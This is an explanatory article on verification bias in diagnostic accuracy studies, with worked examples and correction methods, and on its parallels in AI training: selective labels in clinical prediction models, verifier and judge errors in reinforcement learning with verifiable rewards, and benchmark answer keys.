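# Verification Bias in Diagnostic Studies and Its Lessons for AI Training Labels Derived from Outcomes

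## How a test is measured against the truth, in medicine and in AI training

Verification bias is an error in the measured accuracy of a diagnostic test. It arises when researchers check the true condition of only some of the people tested, and the choice of whom to check depends on the test result or on something else about the patient. Medical statisticians have studied it since the 1970s. Machine learning has a similar problem, because developers train and evaluate many AI systems on outcomes that were recorded for only some cases, often by an error-prone procedure.

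Exercise testing for heart disease is a standard example. A patient walks on a treadmill while a machine records the heart's electrical activity, and certain changes in the trace suggest a narrowed coronary artery. To check whether the artery is narrow, a cardiologist performs an angiogram, which involves threading a catheter to the heart, injecting dye and taking X-rays. The procedure is invasive and expensive, so doctors order it for many patients with a positive exercise test and for few with a negative one. Suppose a hospital wants to know how accurate its exercise test is and looks up everyone who had both procedures. The records will include many positive results that an angiogram confirmed or refuted, but very few of the test's misses, because most patients with a narrow artery and a negative result never had an angiogram.

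The imbalance can be large. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) reproduces data from a study of 487 people who came to an emergency room with chest pain and had stress echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress. Of the 80 people with a positive result, 62.5% went on to angiography, compared with 6.9% of the 407 with a negative result, which left 379 negative results unchecked. Philbrick followed 205 consecutive exercise tests at two hospital laboratories and found that 3% of the patients would have entered a typical study of the test's accuracy, given the usual exclusions and the requirement of an angiogram.

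### The two-by-two table

Statisticians call the test under study the index test, and the procedure they take as the truth the reference standard. Here the exercise test is the index test and the angiogram is the reference standard. To see what a study ought to find, take a population of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom have the disease, and suppose that everyone receives both the index test and a reference standard that never errs. (Alonzo uses the same population at a tenth of the size.)

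| | Diseased | Not diseased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 800 true positives | 900 false positives | 1,700 |
| Test negative | 200 false negatives | 8,100 true negatives | 8,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Two of the basic measures divide by the column totals. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of diseased people who test positive: 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative: 8,100 of 9,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, here 10%. The missing angiograms clearly distort sensitivity, because it depends on the count of false negatives. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2013) quoted Joseph Ladapo, who led a systematic review of referral rates, as saying that the sensitivity of exercise testing is "much lower than previously reported".

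The rows give the two predictive values, which matter more to a patient who already has a result. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, 800 of 1,700, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right, 8,100 of 8,300, or 98%. More than half of the positive results are false, even though the test is right about 90% of healthy people, because the prevalence, the share of all cases that are truly positive, is only 10%. If half the people tested were ill, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 89% and a negative predictive value of 82%.

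Real data show the same effect. In *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Broemeling (2011) analyzes a cohort of 1,465 people who all had an exercise test and an angiogram. The exercise test had a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 74%, fairly close to the values for the test in the table. Yet only about 61% of the people who tested negative were free of disease. These figures imply that roughly 70% of the cohort had coronary disease, which is perhaps to be expected among people whose doctors thought an angiogram was worthwhile.

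A single number for the whole table is often convenient, but the share of correct results is a poor choice. The test above is right in 8,900 of 10,000 cases, or 89%, while a "test" that declares everyone healthy is right in 90%. Youden's J, which Weisstein, in *Youden's J Statistic*, traces to a 1950 paper by W. J. Youden, avoids this problem. It is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or equivalently the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For the test in the table, J is 80% minus 10%, or 0.7. It is zero for any test that comes out positive equally often in the sick and the well, including the one that calls everyone healthy.

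J gives both kinds of error equal weight, so it doesn't show how a test's errors are split between them. A test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% also has a J of 0.7, but in this population it would produce 1,800 false positives instead of 900.

### Where the term comes from

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, sought to explain why many tests had proved valueless after an optimistic start. They reviewed a series of investigations and found two main faults. Some studies had too narrow a range of patients, and almost any test looks good if a study compares only the very ill with the very healthy. In others, the test interpretation and the diagnosis were not independent of each other. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker that doctors had hoped would detect bowel cancer, and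 the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

Begg and Greenes followed in 1983 with a paper that treated the selection of patients for verification as a statistical problem and offered a correction. Alonzo credits them with the name "verification bias" and credits Ransohoff and Feinstein with the older name "work-up bias". The Catalog of Bias entry *Verification bias* treats the two names as equivalent.

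Looking for such faults is now routine in medicine. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version of a tool that reviewers use to judge the risk of bias in accuracy studies. One of its early steps is to describe the ideal trial for the question. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that a study should report when its index test is an AI system.

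### Labels, rewards and verifiers

Many AI models learn from examples paired with the right answer, called the label. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) describe a case similar to the exercise test. They trained models to read an electrocardiogram and predict whether the patient would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, as a stand-in for an acute blockage. Only patients whom a clinician had sent for catheterization could have that label. Machine learning researchers call this situation selective labels. Schubert and colleagues credit the term to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017 and trace the underlying problem to the papers of 1978 and 1983.

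Language models also learn by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, which is a question or a task. The answer receives a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the policy to make answers with high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from another model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a simpler method, in which a function checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

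That checking function is called the verifier. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi survey 58 studies of verifier errors and sort verifiers by what they compare an answer with. Some extract the final answer and match it against an answer key. Others run the output, for instance by putting a program the policy wrote through a test suite. The rest are other language models, which read the answer and give a verdict. A language model that grades outputs is called a judge, whether its verdicts are used in training or only in evaluation.

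RLVR commonly turns verdicts into a training signal through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Structure Over Scale* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues in 2024. The policy generates several answers to one prompt, say eight, and the verifier scores each 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

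This calculation uses only the verifier's verdict, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same +1.73 as a right one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reasonably describes such rewards as often less noisy than human preferences, and the verifier's signal as deterministic or nearly so. But a deterministic verifier can make the same mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a program that compares strings of characters and so may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

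The measures from the two-by-two table apply directly to a verifier, with acceptance as the positive result. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, for a J of about 0.90. A language-model verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, for a J of about 0.50. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of RLVR in which the sign of J determines whether training improves the policy.

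Not all published error figures for judges are rates of this kind. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found that roughly 60 to 65% of its three best judges' errors were acceptances of a wrong answer. This share of errors depends on how many wrong answers the judges were given. In the 10,000-case table, 900 of the 1,100 errors (82%) are false positives, although the test's false positive rate (10%) is half its false negative rate (20%). Prevalence matters as much here as in medicine. For a verifier, it is the share of the policy's answers that are truly correct, and it changes as the policy learns.

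### Matching the parts

The table below pairs the parts of a diagnostic study with their counterparts in AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with an answer key or tests, that people use to compare models.

| | Diagnostic study | Clinical prediction model | RLVR | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index test | Exercise test | Model that reads an electrocardiogram | Policy, which offers each answer as correct | Model under evaluation |
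| Reference standard | Angiogram | Angiogram, or the treatment that follows it | Verifier, with its answer key, test suite or judge | Answer key or test suite |
| Decision to verify | Doctor's referral | Clinician's decision to test | Choice of which prompts and outputs to score | Choice of which tasks to include, and which verdicts to recheck |

The RLVR column fits only loosely because a policy offers every answer as correct. It issues no negatives, so it has no sensitivity or specificity of its own, only a pass rate. Auditing the verifier allows a full two-by-two table, with the verifier as the index test and something more trustworthy as the reference standard. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) constructs that standard by rewriting a reference answer in a way that provably keeps its meaning. Any rejection of the rewritten version is therefore a false negative, and no expert has to rule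 on it.

In both medicine and AI training, a reported accuracy figure depends on which cases were verified, how good the reference standard is, and whether the test and the standard share errors.

Medicine distinguishes two faults in the choice of cases. Partial verification means applying the reference standard to only some cases, in a way related to the index test or the patient, as with the exercise test. Differential verification means using one reference standard for some cases and another for the rest. The Catalog of Bias gives the example of D-dimer, a blood test for clots in the lung. Patients who tested positive had a lung scan, while those who tested negative had only routine follow-up, so a negative result could be counted as correct even if the patient had a clot that caused no symptoms and cleared up in the meantime. In RLVR, the choice depends partly on cost, because somebody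 has to supply the answer key. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) treats the selection of prompts for labelling as a research problem in itself.

The quality of the reference standard matters because every disagreement with it counts as an error by the index test, even when the index test was right. AI benchmarks have the same problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites the public issue tracker of EvalPlus, a project that maintains code benchmarks, where users have documented wrong tests and wrong reference solutions for individual programming tasks.

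Shared errors are harder to notice, because a mistake made by both the index test and the reference standard appears in the data as agreement. Ransohoff and Feinstein demanded independence to guard against a similar problem. Independence is difficult to arrange when one language model grades another. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that the panel is worth about two independent votes. Training can also create overlap that was not there at the start. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives, whereas a cardiologist's mistakes do not change a patient's arteries.

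## When only some cases are verified: the bias and its correction

Suppose a hospital gives an angiogram to everyone with a positive exercise test and to a random 10% of people with a negative one. In the population of 10,000, that means all 1,700 people who tested positive and 830 of the 8,300 who tested negative. Leaving chance variation aside, the 830 include 20 of the test's 200 misses and 810 of its 8,100 true negatives.

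| | Diseased | Not diseased | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 800 | 900 | 0 | 1,700 |
| Test negative | 20 | 810 | 7,470 | 8,300 |

A researcher who drops the 7,470 unverified people gets a sensitivity of 800/820, or 97.6%, and a specificity of 810/1,710, or 47.4%. The true sensitivity is 80% and the true specificity is 90%, so dropping these people makes the test look better at detecting illness than it is and much worse at clearing healthy people.

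Both predictive values match those in the full table. The positive predictive value is 800/1,700 (47%), and the negative predictive value is 810/830 (98%). Each uses a single row, and everyone in a row had the same chance of an angiogram, so partial verification doesn't change the proportions within the row. Sensitivity and specificity are biased because each uses a column, which combines a row the hospital verified in full with a row in which it verified only a tenth of the patients.

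To calculate the size of the error, let *a* be the share of positives that the hospital verifies and *b* the share of negatives. Among diseased people in the full table, the odds of a positive result are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. Among verified diseased people they are 800*a* to 200*b*, which is the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. With *a*/*b* = 10, the odds become 40 to 1, for an apparent sensitivity of 97.6%. Among verified healthy people, the odds of a negative result fall by the same factor, from 9 to 1 to 0.9 to 1, for an apparent specificity of 47.4%. Because only the ratio matters, a hospital that verified half of its positives and 5% of its negatives would do far fewer angiograms and get the same wrong figures. The same arithmetic applies to an audit of AI outputs that rechecks flagged outputs more often than others.

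If doctors verify negatives more often than positives, the bias is reversed. De Groot, Dendukuri and colleagues (2012), in *Adjusting for Partial Verification or Workup Bias in Meta-Analyses of Diagnostic Accuracy*, found bias in both directions when they pooled 17 studies of a tissue stain for HER-2, a protein that marks an aggressive form of breast cancer. Laboratories score the stain from 0 to 3+, and often send samples with an ambiguous score of 2+ for a more expensive genetic test. When 2+ counted as positive, ignoring this selective verification made sensitivity too high and specificity too low. When only 3+ counted as positive, the heavily verified 2+ samples became negatives, which made sensitivity too low and specificity too high.

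### Begg and Greenes's correction

Begg and Greenes start from the quantities that selection has left intact. Bayes' rule expresses sensitivity in terms of the predictive values and the share of people with each test result:

sensitivity = P(D | T+) P(T+) / [P(D | T+) P(T+) + P(D | T−) P(T−)]

Here D stands for disease, and T+ and T− for a positive and a negative test. The hospital knows that P(T+) is 17% and P(T−) is 83% from everyone it tested. It can estimate the other two terms from the people it verified, among whom 800 of 1,700 positives and 20 of 830 negatives had the disease.

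If 20 of the 830 verified negatives were ill, then about 200 of all 8,300 negatives were ill (8,300 × 20/830). Sensitivity is therefore 800/(800 + 200), or 80%. The remaining 8,100 negatives were healthy, which gives a specificity of 8,100/9,000, or 90%.

Inverse probability weighting gives the same result. It weights each verified person by one divided by the probability that the hospital would verify someone like them. A verified positive counts once, and a verified negative counts ten times, once for themselves and nine times for people the hospital didn't check. The 20 misses become 200 and the 810 true negatives become 8,100. The two methods must agree here because the weight for negatives, 8,300/830, is the scaling factor that Begg and Greenes apply.

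The two methods can give different estimates once the calculation includes other facts about the patient, such as age. Begg and Greenes's method then needs a model of who is ill, while weighting needs a model of whom doctors verify, and either model may be wrong. For tests with a continuous score, Alonzo recommends "doubly robust" estimators, which use both models and converge on the right answer if at least one is correct.

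### What the correction assumes

Both methods assume that the true status is missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded information, the decision to verify does not depend on who is ill. Verified negatives can then represent unverified ones with the same recorded information. A random 10% sample satisfies this assumption by design.

Hospitals rarely choose at random which patients to verify. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives several reasons. When doctors scan for distant spread of oesophageal cancer, surgeons can biopsy only the spots that light up, so a clear scan leaves nothing to sample. Doctors now consider it unethical to perform an angiogram for a blood clot in the lung on a low-risk patient. In a study of 1,000 men screened for prostate cancer, 145 qualified for a biopsy, but 54 of those never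 had one, for unknown reasons.

If a recorded fact is associated with both the disease and the decision to verify, the correction has to include it. Suppose that 2,000 of the 8,300 people with a negative test report chest pain, and 160 of them are ill. Of the other 6,300, 40 are ill. Doctors order angiograms for 25% of the people with pain, or 500 people, and find 40 cases that the test missed. They order angiograms for 5% of the people without pain, or 315 people, and find 2.

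An analyst who ignores the pain sees 42 ill people among 815, scales up to 428 misses, and reports a sensitivity of 65%. Scaling up separately for patients with and without pain gives 40 × 4 + 2 × 20 = 200 misses and the correct sensitivity of 80%. The negative predictive value is also biased. Among the verified negatives it is 773/815, or 95%, instead of 98%. De Groot and colleagues point out that predictive values are unbiased only if doctors use the index test alone to choose whom to verify.

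With many recorded facts, the groups become too small to correct one by one, so analysts use a regression model or multiple imputation. In multiple imputation, a program fits a model that predicts disease from the test result and everything else on record, then draws a plausible true status for each unverified person. In the first example, each of the 7,470 unverified negatives would have about a 2.4% chance of being ill, which adds roughly 180 cases to the 20 that the angiograms found. The program repeats the draw many times, calculates sensitivity and specificity in each completed data set, and averages the results. The spread between data sets widens the confidence interval to account for the program having guessed most of the statuses.

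*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies the main correction methods to one set of records. The records cover 2,688 patients who had a thallium scan of the heart, only 471 of whom also had an angiogram.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Verified patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| Begg and Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% |
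| Begg and Greenes, with age | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Multiple imputation | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| Multiple imputation, with age | 81.8% | 58.6% |
| Model in which verification may depend on the disease itself | 71.2% | 64.4% |

The four corrections that assume disease status is missing at random differ by less than four points in sensitivity, so choosing between them matters much less than correcting at all. According to Alonzo, Harel and Zhou claimed in 2006 that multiple imputation performed better than Begg and Greenes's method, but other researchers later found computational errors in their work. A 2011 comparison found that the two methods gave similar results when the pattern of verification was simple, and recommended imputation when it was complicated or unknown. Imputation's advantage seems mainly practical, since it accommodates many variables and standard software can do it. It does not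 correct for influences that were not recorded.

Dropping the assumption, as in the last row of the table, lowers sensitivity by another ten points. We can't tell from the records which figure is closer to the true sensitivity. De Groot and colleagues say the assumption can't be tested with the data at hand, because a test would require the missing information. Alonzo does describe a statistical test, which checks whether true status helps predict verification in a regression model. But the test is only as reliable as the model's assumed form, since nobody has observed the true status of the unverified patients.

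### When doctors act on signs that nobody recorded

A doctor may send a patient for an angiogram because the patient looks grey and short of breath, but record neither sign. Among patients who tested negative, the verified ones are then sicker than the unverified ones in a way that no recorded variable captures.

Without any assumption about how doctors chose which patients to verify, the data give only bounds on sensitivity and specificity. If the 7,470 unverified negatives in the 10,000-person example are all healthy, sensitivity is 800/820, or 97.6%, and specificity is 90.2%. If they are all ill, sensitivity is 800/8,290, or 9.7%, and specificity is 47.4%. The uncorrected figures combine the highest sensitivity with the lowest specificity, and they cannot both be true because the first requires all 7,470 people to be healthy and the second requires them all to be ill.

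Alonzo describes a 2003 method by Kosinski and Barnhart that plots every pair of sensitivity and specificity consistent with the observed counts, and applies it to the stress echocardiography study of 487 emergency patients. Using verified patients only, sensitivity is 74.1% and specificity is 65.0%, a pair that lies outside the plotted region. If sensitivity were 74.1%, at most about ten of the 379 unverified patients who tested negative could have had the disease, so specificity would have to be at least 91%.

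Begg and Greenes's method gives a sensitivity of 24.0% and a specificity of 94.4% for the same study. These figures are possible but may well be wrong. Doctors verified only 28 of the 407 negatives, and 15 of the 28 had coronary disease. The correction assumes that the other 379 had the disease at the same rate, which implies that about 59% of everyone who came in with chest pain had it. If doctors picked the 28 because they looked unwell, which seems likely, the true sensitivity is higher than 24%. Without the correction's assumption, the counts are consistent with any sensitivity from 10% to 83%.

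Bounds this wide are of little use to a doctor, but a modest assumption can narrow them. In 1993 Zhou extended Begg and Greenes's method by adding a ratio, the probability that doctors verify an ill person divided by the probability that they verify a healthy person with the same test result. In the 10,000-person example, a ratio of 1 among people who tested negative gives the same 80% sensitivity as before. If doctors were twice as likely to verify the ill, the 20 misses would represent about 101 in the whole population, and sensitivity would be 89%. If they were half as likely, it would be 67%. Alonzo notes that the ratio is usually unknown and hard to estimate. Still, a range of 67% to 89%, with the assumption stated, is more informative than a single corrected figure.

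If the hospital verifies no negatives, the correction has no verified negatives to scale up. The hospital can use an outside estimate of prevalence instead, and Arifin and Yusof mention a Bayesian method for this. If 10% of the 10,000 people are ill, the test found 800 of 1,000 ill people, and its sensitivity is 80%. But if the outside estimate is 15% when the true prevalence is 10%, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of 53%.

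### Too few misses to count

Even a random sample of negatives can be too small. If the hospital verifies 83 negatives instead of 830, it should find about two misses, each representing 100 misses in the population.

| Misses found among 83 | Estimated misses among 8,300 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 88.9% |
| 2 | 200 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 300 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 400 | 66.7% |

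By chance alone, about one such study in seven would find no misses, and another one in seven would find four or more. Specificity stays at about 90% in every row because there are so many true negatives.

Begg and Greenes's confidence interval formula shows the same weakness. With 830 verified negatives and 20 misses, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 73% to 87%, and about 97% of the variance comes from the verified negatives. With 83 verified negatives and two misses, the interval runs from 58% to 102%. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so the formula's large-sample approximation has clearly failed at that sample size.

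Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated the problem for a test with a continuous score. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They simulated 5,000 people, 10% of them ill, and set the true AUC at 0.750. They then revealed the true status of about 10% of the 5,000. The chance of being verified rose from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of scores to 34% in the highest. Verification depended only on the score, so the missing-at-random assumption held exactly.

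Cronin and Vickers drew the verified group five times from the same 5,000 people and corrected each result. The five AUCs were 0.550, 0.690, 0.790, 0.812 and 0.852, which range from a nearly useless test to a very good one. The verified groups contained between zero and four misses (ill people with scores below the median), compared with 99 in the full data. The draw with four misses had the highest AUC, so the number of misses alone doesn't determine the AUC. Their scores probably matter too, because one miss in the lowest tenth of scores stands for well over a hundred people.

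Across 2,000 repetitions, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, so the method was nearly unbiased. But the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 when everyone was verified. Cronin and Vickers estimated that this loss of precision was equivalent to shrinking the study from 5,000 people to about 100. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

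Verifying more people helped only if it found more missed cases. With 60% verified by the original pattern, the range narrowed to 0.713 to 0.786. Cronin and Vickers then changed the pattern so that 60% were still verified, but almost none of them had low scores. The range widened again, to 0.552 to 0.819, and the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

They found the same fragility in published studies. A study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on 435 women and no observed misses. A single miss would have reduced it to 70%. In a study of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, one miss among men under 60 with very low readings would have lowered the AUC from 0.86 to about 0.78. But a study of 14,273 heart patients had 32 misses and a corrected sensitivity of 65%. Changing the number of misses to 25 or 40 would have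 moved that sensitivity by only three percentage points.

Bootstrapping, a common way to get a confidence interval by resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem. If the data contain no misses, the resamples won't either, and each will give a sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers suggest planning in advance to verify a random sample of negatives large enough to contain an adequate number of misses. They acknowledge that this puts people with no sign of disease through an unnecessary and sometimes harmful procedure.

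### Two reference standards in one study

Many studies give patients who test negative a milder check instead. This is called differential verification, and it can look like complete verification because it leaves no gaps in the table. In the 2011 paper, De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple test for a broken elbow, which asks whether the patient can straighten the arm. Researchers planned X-rays for patients who couldn't and a telephone call after 7 to 10 days for those who could, but 181 of the patients who could straighten the arm had an X-ray anyway. De Groot and colleagues used these patients to apply the correction for partial verification, with the X-ray as the only standard. The negative predictive value dropped below the 97% that doctors wanted before they would rely on the test.

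A pathologist who examines a removed appendix will find even slight inflammation, while follow-up detects only the cases that don't settle by themselves. De Groot and colleagues argue that follow-up, though milder, may be closer to what a surgeon needs to know. But appendicitis means something different under each check, so a sensitivity that combines them is hard to interpret. The group advises reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard.

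A recent example is MASAI, a breast screening trial in Sweden. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent only the highest-scoring tenth or so to two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas. The index test is the whole reading procedure, and a positive result is a recall for further examination.

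Women whom the radiologists recalled had an examination straight away. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) counted a cancer only if pathologists had confirmed it in tissue from a biopsy or surgery. The other women, about 98% of the total, had no further examination. The researchers learned of a missed cancer only if it was later diagnosed as an interval cancer. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) define this as a cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

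Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, a significant difference (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, but it met the trial's main goal of showing that the interval cancer rate with AI support was not more than 20% worse.

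The counts are enough to recalculate the sensitivities. Hernström and colleagues report that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, and the rates above imply about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively. Screening therefore found 338 of about 420 cancers (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of about 355 (73.8%) in the other. Roughly two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest comes from having about 11 fewer interval cancers.

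The two groups were almost equal in size and should have contained about the same number of cancers, but the trial counted 420 in the group with AI-supported reading and 355 in the group with standard reading. Some of the gap may be chance. The rest would be tumors that AI-supported reading found early and that would not have caused symptoms within two years. When standard reading missed such a tumor, the trial counted the woman as a true negative.

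How to interpret the 65 extra cancers depends on whether they would have caused harm. If all of them were dangerous and the standard group had 65 more that nobody found, the sensitivity of standard reading was 262/420, or 62%, and the advantage of AI support is larger than reported. If none of them would have caused harm, it is fairer to leave them out, and AI support has a sensitivity of 273/355, or 77%, only three percentage points above standard reading. Hernström and colleagues give some evidence against the second possibility. The additional cancers were mainly small invasive ones, and although AI support also found more cancers still confined to the milk ducts (68 against 45), it found no more of the lowest grade. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three reports measured deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have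 caused harm.

The number of interval cancers is also an imperfect measure of how many cancers radiologists overlooked. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, the report of another screening trial, lists three explanations for interval cancers. The radiologist may have missed the tumor, the tumor may have been invisible on a mammogram, or it may have grown so fast that it wasn't there yet at screening, in which case the negative result was correct.

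Researchers in other screening programs have tried to avoid the problem of slow-growing tumors by using the incidence method, which compares the number of interval cancers with the number expected without screening and ignores the cancers that screening found. For a bowel screening program in Florence, *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test in the Florence District* gives a two-year sensitivity of 80.3% by the usual method (65 cancers found and 16 interval cancers) and 71.5% by the incidence method. The incidence method's weakness is that it assumes people who attend screening have the same underlying risk as the general population.

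A randomized trial largely removes that weakness when the aim is to compare the groups, because both should have the same expected number of cancers without screening. The ratio of their interval cancers therefore equals the ratio of the shares of cancers they missed. By this method, screening with AI support missed 12% fewer cancers than standard reading, though the uncertainty range includes no improvement. The statistically significant gain in sensitivity thus depends on counting the additional cancers found at screening as cancers that needed finding.

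The Swedish trial at least applied the same two standards to both groups. Most studies can't do that because they run an AI system on old mammograms. Of 13 studies that Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, only two were prospective evaluations or randomized trials. In a Danish study of old mammograms, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, the radiologists' original decisions had determined who got a work-up. If the AI system flagged a woman whom they had cleared, nobody examined her, and the flag counted as a false positive unless a cancer surfaced later. The reference standard therefore favored the radiologists. The Danish researchers reduced the problem by also counting cancers found at the next screening round and later, so that some of the system's early flags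 could be confirmed.

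## Training on outcomes that only some people have

Sensitivity and specificity describe a whole group of patients, and Begg and Greenes's method can correct them with a few counts. A developer training a predictive model on hospital records needs a label for each patient, but many patients never had the test that would supply one. Developers usually either count the untested patients as healthy or leave them out of the training data.

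### Counting untested patients as healthy

Suppose two groups of patients each have a true disease rate of 20%. Doctors test 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, choosing at random within each group, and the test is always right. If untested patients are counted as healthy, 16% of the first group and 8% of the second will be recorded as having the disease. A model that can tell the groups apart will predict half as much risk for the second as for the first. If it can't tell them apart and the groups are the same size, it will predict a 12% risk for everyone, which is too low for both groups.

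Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call such a difference in testing rates disparate censorship. They reserve the word undertesting for differences between patients at equal risk. Many models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, have this problem. Their definition of sepsis requires laboratory results, so patients without those results are automatically labeled negative. Researchers defend labeling untested patients negative by arguing that a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction of people whom doctors test.

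Chang and colleagues compared the testing of Black and white patients in MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records that researchers often use to train clinical models. It contains about 338,000 admissions of white patients and 80,000 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. The lower rates don't prove undertesting, since the groups may differ in how many patients need each test, but a model trained on these records could learn the difference whatever its cause.

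Hospitals often use a model only to rank patients, for instance to decide whom to examine first. If doctors test riskier patients more often, the recorded disease rates will be too low but still in the right order. The order can reverse when doctors test a riskier group less often. If a group with a 30% disease rate has a 40% chance of being tested, its recorded rate is 12%, below the 16% recorded for the first group in the example.

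Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that used AUC to compare how well a model ranked patients in two groups. When doctors missed cases in the lower-risk group, the gap in AUC never exceeded 0.01, even when they missed nearly all of that group's cases. When they missed cases in the higher-risk group, the gap grew with the number missed. The recorded inputs in these simulations determined exactly who was ill, which is much more favorable than real hospital data.

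### Leaving untested patients out

Training only on tested patients keeps false negatives out of the labels. It also harms a model less than it harms a measurement of sensitivity, because a model estimates a kind of predictive value: the share of people with certain inputs who are ill. Predictive values remain accurate under partial verification if doctors choose whom to verify using only recorded information. Chang and Wiens (2024) note in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that under this condition, a model trained only on tested patients can converge on the right risk for everyone.

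Doctors may test almost everyone with a certain symptom and almost nobody without it. The training data then contain few or no labels for patients without the symptom, and inverse weighting becomes unstable because the few who were tested receive very large weights. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail on such data even if everything relevant was recorded.

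A worse problem arises when doctors act on information that the model never receives. Schubert and colleagues show that, in that case, a model trained on tested patients can rank untested patients backwards.

### The electrocardiogram study

Schubert and colleagues used a stent or bypass within ten days as their label, and this covers several kinds of heart disease. Some blockages produce clear changes in the electrocardiogram. Unstable angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood but blood tests show no damage, can occur with a normal electrocardiogram. Doctors then have to find it from symptoms and further tests.

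Schubert and colleagues therefore divide the outcome into disease that shows on the trace and hidden disease that doesn't. A patient with either is positive. In the simplest version, hidden disease is equally common whatever the trace looks like. If everyone had an angiogram, hidden disease would limit how accurate a model could be but would not bias what it learns.

Doctors see more than the trace, however. They order an angiogram for a patient with a quiet trace mainly when something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms or an abnormal blood test, and hidden disease makes such signs more likely. Among patients with the same trace, let *p* be the probability that doctors test someone who has the hidden disease, and *q* the probability that they test someone who doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives

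odds of hidden disease among the tested = odds in the population × *p*/*q*

odds of hidden disease among the untested = odds in the population × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)

Suppose that 10% of people have the hidden disease, or odds of 1 to 9. Among people with a quiet trace, doctors test 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. The odds among those tested are then 8 to 9, so 47% of them have the hidden disease, compared with 2.4% of the untested.

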